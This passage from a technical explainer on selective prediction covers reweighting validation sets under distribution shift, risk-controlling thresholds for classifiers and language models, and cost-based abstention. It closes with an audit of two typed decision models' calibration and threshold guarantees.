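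If the mix of inputs changes but the chance of error on each kind of input stays the same, a user can reweight the validation set. Let $w_i$ be how much more common input $i$ is in future use than in validation, and $y_{f,i}$ its failure label. Then

$$\text{weighted selective risk} = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{accepted}} w_i\,y_{f,i}}{\sum_{i\ \text{accepted}} w_i}.$$

Suppose a validation set has 800 clear scans and 200 blurred ones, but a new hospital sends equal numbers of each. To match the new mix, each clear scan gets a weight of 0.625 and each blurred scan a weight of 2.5. A threshold accepts 700 clear scans with 14 errors and 100 blurred scans with 10 errors. The selective risk is 3.0% unweighted and 4.9% weighted, so a threshold that meets a 4% target on the validation set would miss it at the new hospital.

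Several papers from 2026 combine weights of this kind with risk guarantees. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) weights the labelled cases used to choose which new predictions to accept. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) uses labelled data from the old setting and unlabelled data from the new one, and assumes an upper limit on the weights. Its method returns either a certified threshold or a refusal, and rejecting every prediction never counts as a success.

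*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights can require more labelled data, because a few cases then determine the result. By a common rule of thumb, the 1,000 weighted scans in the example carry as much information as 640 unweighted ones. Errors in estimating the weights require a separate allowance.

Reweighting can't help if the chance of error on the same kind of input changes. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) instead labels a random sample from each window of recent inputs and computes a new upper bound on selective risk, which requires a continuing supply of labels.

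### Missed targets in language models

The same rules apply to a language model's answers once a grader has labelled them. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) works with any uncertainty score and chooses the loosest threshold whose upper bound on the error rate meets the target. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) sets a threshold for the individual statements in a long text. Its guarantee allows the risk to exceed the target by a small margin. In each experiment, the measured risk was consistently close to the target across 100 fresh validation sets.

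A threshold can't meet a strict target if the most confident answers contain too many errors. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) found this problem with semantic entropy, which is zero when all sampled answers have the same meaning. Suppose 40% of the questions have zero entropy and the model gets 12% of them wrong. The strictest threshold that accepts any answers then has a selective risk of 12%, so it can't meet a target of 5%.

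Phillips and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions. They tuned each threshold with the simple rule, without an upper bound. On biomedical questions, entropy-based scores for Ministral 8B did not bring the error rate below 15% at any useful coverage, which left it well above strict targets. Adding a classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal representation of the question brought the error rate closer to those targets. The combination helped in most tests, but not with semantic entropy on a set of harder medical questions.

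Their main measure, target calibration error, is the average distance between the target error rate and the rate achieved, for targets from 5% to 30%. It penalizes an error rate below the target as much as one equally far above it, though only the higher rate exceeds the allowed limit. When a threshold accepts no answers, the measure uses the model's overall error rate, which may exaggerate the failures at very strict targets.

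### When costs require a probability

Suppose an error costs $L$ and a review costs $r$. By Chow's rule, accepting a prediction that has probability $p$ of being correct is cheaper than a review when

$$p > 1 - \frac{r}{L}.$$

If the costs are the same for every case, the user doesn't need to know $p$. A single cut-off is enough, on any score that separates failures from correct predictions well, and the user can choose it with the validation set. With $r = 1$ and $L = 4$, accepting all ten photographs costs 12 and reviewing all ten costs 10. Accepting the seven with the highest scores costs 7, from one error and three reviews, and no other cut-off costs less.

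A single cut-off doesn't work when the cost of an error, $L$, varies between cases. With $r = 5$, the required probability is 0.95 when $L = 100$ and 0.50 when $L = 10$. A prediction with an 80% chance of being correct has an expected error cost of 20 when $L = 100$, which is more than $r$, so it needs a review. When $L = 10$, the expected cost is only 2, so the system should accept the prediction. The user can't tell from the order of the scores which predictions reach 0.95 or 0.50. Fitting a separate cut-off for each of these two kinds of case would amount to calibrating the score at two points. If every case has its own cost, the score has to be a probability throughout its range.

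The abstention utility in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) expresses the same rule for a whole set of answers:

$$U = \text{coverage}\times(1 - \text{selective risk} - t),$$

where $t$ is the required probability of being correct. With $t = 1 - r/L$, multiplying $U$ by $L$ gives the average saving compared with reviewing everything. At a threshold of 0.80, the system accepts 60% of the ten photographs with a selective risk of one in six. If $L = 10$, this saves 2 per photograph. If $L = 100$, it loses 7, so reviewing everything would be better.

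If mistakes do more harm in some cases than in others, the probability also has to be right for each kind of case. Suppose a model always has a confidence of 0.96 and is right on 99% of the cases where a mistake does little harm and 93% of those where it does a lot. If there are equal numbers of each, the model is calibrated overall, but a cut-off of 0.95 accepts all the high-harm cases even though the model's accuracy on them is below 95%.

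### Other uses that need a probability

If a program shows a user that an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, about one in ten such answers should be wrong. An uncalibrated score can still support a label such as "check this first", which only requires ranking answers by how likely they are to be wrong.

The result of combining a score with other evidence also depends on the score's numerical value. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the prediction is correct. Suppose a second test gives a result that is four times as likely when the prediction is wrong as when it is right. If the result and the score are otherwise unrelated, the odds fall to 9/4, or a probability of 0.69. If an overconfident model had reported 0.99 for the same prediction, the combined probability would be 0.96, and the user would probably ignore the warning.

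Scores from different models must be on a common scale to be compared. Suppose model A gives 0.99 to its correct predictions and 0.98 to its failures, while model B gives 0.60 and 0.50. Each has a failure AUROC of 1. If the models supply equal numbers of correct predictions and equal numbers of failures, the AUROC for the pooled scores is only 0.75, because A's failures score higher than B's correct predictions. A system that picks the answer with the higher score would always choose A's, even when A is wrong and B is right. Calibrating both models on the same kind of cases makes their scores comparable.

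With calibrated probabilities, one can also estimate the number of errors in a batch by adding up $1-p$ over its predictions. This only requires the average confidence to match the accuracy.

### An audit of typed decision models

The "System One" models in the rheumatology study are typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer on a list without generating text. Unlike with an ordinary classifier, the caller can change the list with each call.

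Brom audited two such systems in October 2026. Laya has public weights and comes in several versions, while Jev 1.13 is available only through an online service and its design is unpublished. The main test used 2,000 short user requests in Portuguese and in English, each with five possible intentions. Brom used half of the requests for calibration and the other half for the reported results.

The failure AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.96 across the systems and languages, so confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well to very well. Even among answers with a confidence of at least 0.97, Jev made 6 errors in 819 in Portuguese and 5 in 862 in English, and a version of Laya fine-tuned on Portuguese requests made 8 in 896. These error rates are all below 1%, so they don't indicate overconfidence, but a program that treats 0.97 as certainty will sometimes act on a wrong answer.

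Temperature scaling repaired the overall calibration of every Laya version. The largest ECE, for a version tested in English, fell from 0.232 to 0.022. Brom describes three limits:

- One temperature doesn't calibrate every group. The multilingual version had an ECE of 0.045 overall in Portuguese but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Small groups inflate ECE, which explains part of the gap.
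- It may miscalibrate the highest confidences. For the English version of Laya, scaling raised the average cost at a cut-off of 0.99 from 0.83 to 1.01, although this rests on five accepted errors instead of one.
- It can't repair rounded probabilities. Jev rounds to two decimals, and about three quarters of its answers put exactly 1.00 on one option, which no temperature can change.

The rounding also limits which coverage levels are possible. In Portuguese, 728 of Jev's 1,000 answers had a probability of 1.00, so no threshold can accept only the most confident half.

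When a program applies the cost rule directly, better calibration can lower its costs, as the multilingual version shows. If an error costs as much as ten reviews, the cut-off is 0.90. With the model's original probabilities, the average cost per request was 0.99 reviews, about the same as reviewing everything, which costs 1. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.79. When an error costs as much as a hundred reviews, scaling reduced the average cost from 3.04 to 1.28, which is still worse than reviewing everything. A user with such high error costs would need better calibration among the most confident answers or a threshold chosen from labelled data. A threshold chosen this way can also fail if it is based on only a few errors. For the fine-tuned Laya at this cost ratio, the cut-off that had the lowest cost on the calibration half gave an average cost of 0.90 on new requests, compared with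 0.59 for the cost rule.

Brom also tested rules for guaranteeing an error rate. Learn then Test starts with a strict threshold and relaxes it until the upper bound on the error rate exceeds the target. It doesn't have to divide $\delta$ among the thresholds, because it can return a bad one, whose true error rate exceeds the target, only if the first bad one it tests passes by chance. Brom drew 10,000 validation sets of 1,000 requests each from the full 2,000, which stood in for the population, and set $\delta$ to 0.05. The table shows how often each rule chose a threshold that missed a target accuracy of 99%, and how many requests per 1,000 it accepted on average.

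| Model and language | Simple rule, missed | Simple rule, accepted | Learn then Test, missed | Learn then Test, accepted | SGR, missed | SGR, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 38.6% | 848 | 1.4% | 338 | 0.2% | 156 |
| Laya, fine-tuned, Portuguese | 40.8% | 953 | 1.9% | 851 | 0.2% | 776 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version, English | 53.4% | 631 | 1.2% | 214 | 0.0% | 1 |

SGR missed the target far less often than its guarantee allows, so the gap in its proof caused no visible problem here. However, SGR accepted the fewest requests. The simple rule missed its target too often in 147 of 190 evaluations of this kind, while Learn then Test did so in none of them.

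These results hold only for requests like those in the validation set. On about 3,000 other Portuguese requests from the same collection, the accuracy of the fine-tuned Laya fell from 97.5% to 96.5%, and thresholds from Learn then Test missed the 99% target in 30% of the draws.

A change of language did more damage. Brom chose thresholds for Jev on English requests with a target accuracy of 95% and applied them to 51 other language settings. Accuracy met the target in only 8 of them, although Jev's ECE never rose above 0.030. In English, the threshold accepted almost every request and accuracy was 96.2%, so a drop of about 1.2 points was enough to miss the target. A low average calibration error therefore doesn't show that an old threshold still works.

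Choosing the threshold again can help. In two simulated changes that made Laya less accurate, a fixed system fell below 95% accuracy in 94% and 96% of the later windows. Applying Learn then Test again in every window reduced those shares to 37% and 21%, but required 302 and 572 labels per 1,000 requests.

### Which property each use needs

| Use | Property needed | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a fixed share of predictions | Separation | Selective risk at that coverage |
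| Keep errors below a target rate | Separation, and labelled data like the future inputs | Coverage, with the upper bound on selective risk |
| Choose between acceptance and review at fixed costs | Separation | Average cost per case |
| Choose between acceptance and review at varying costs | Both | Average cost per case, with calibration near the cut-offs |
| Tell a user the chance of error | Calibration, and separation if the number is to vary usefully | Reliability diagram and Brier score |
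| Combine the score with other evidence | Both | Log loss or Brier score of the combined probability |
| Choose between answers from different models | Both, with every model calibrated on the same kind of cases | Accuracy of the chosen answers |
| Predict the number of errors in a batch | Average confidence equal to accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy |
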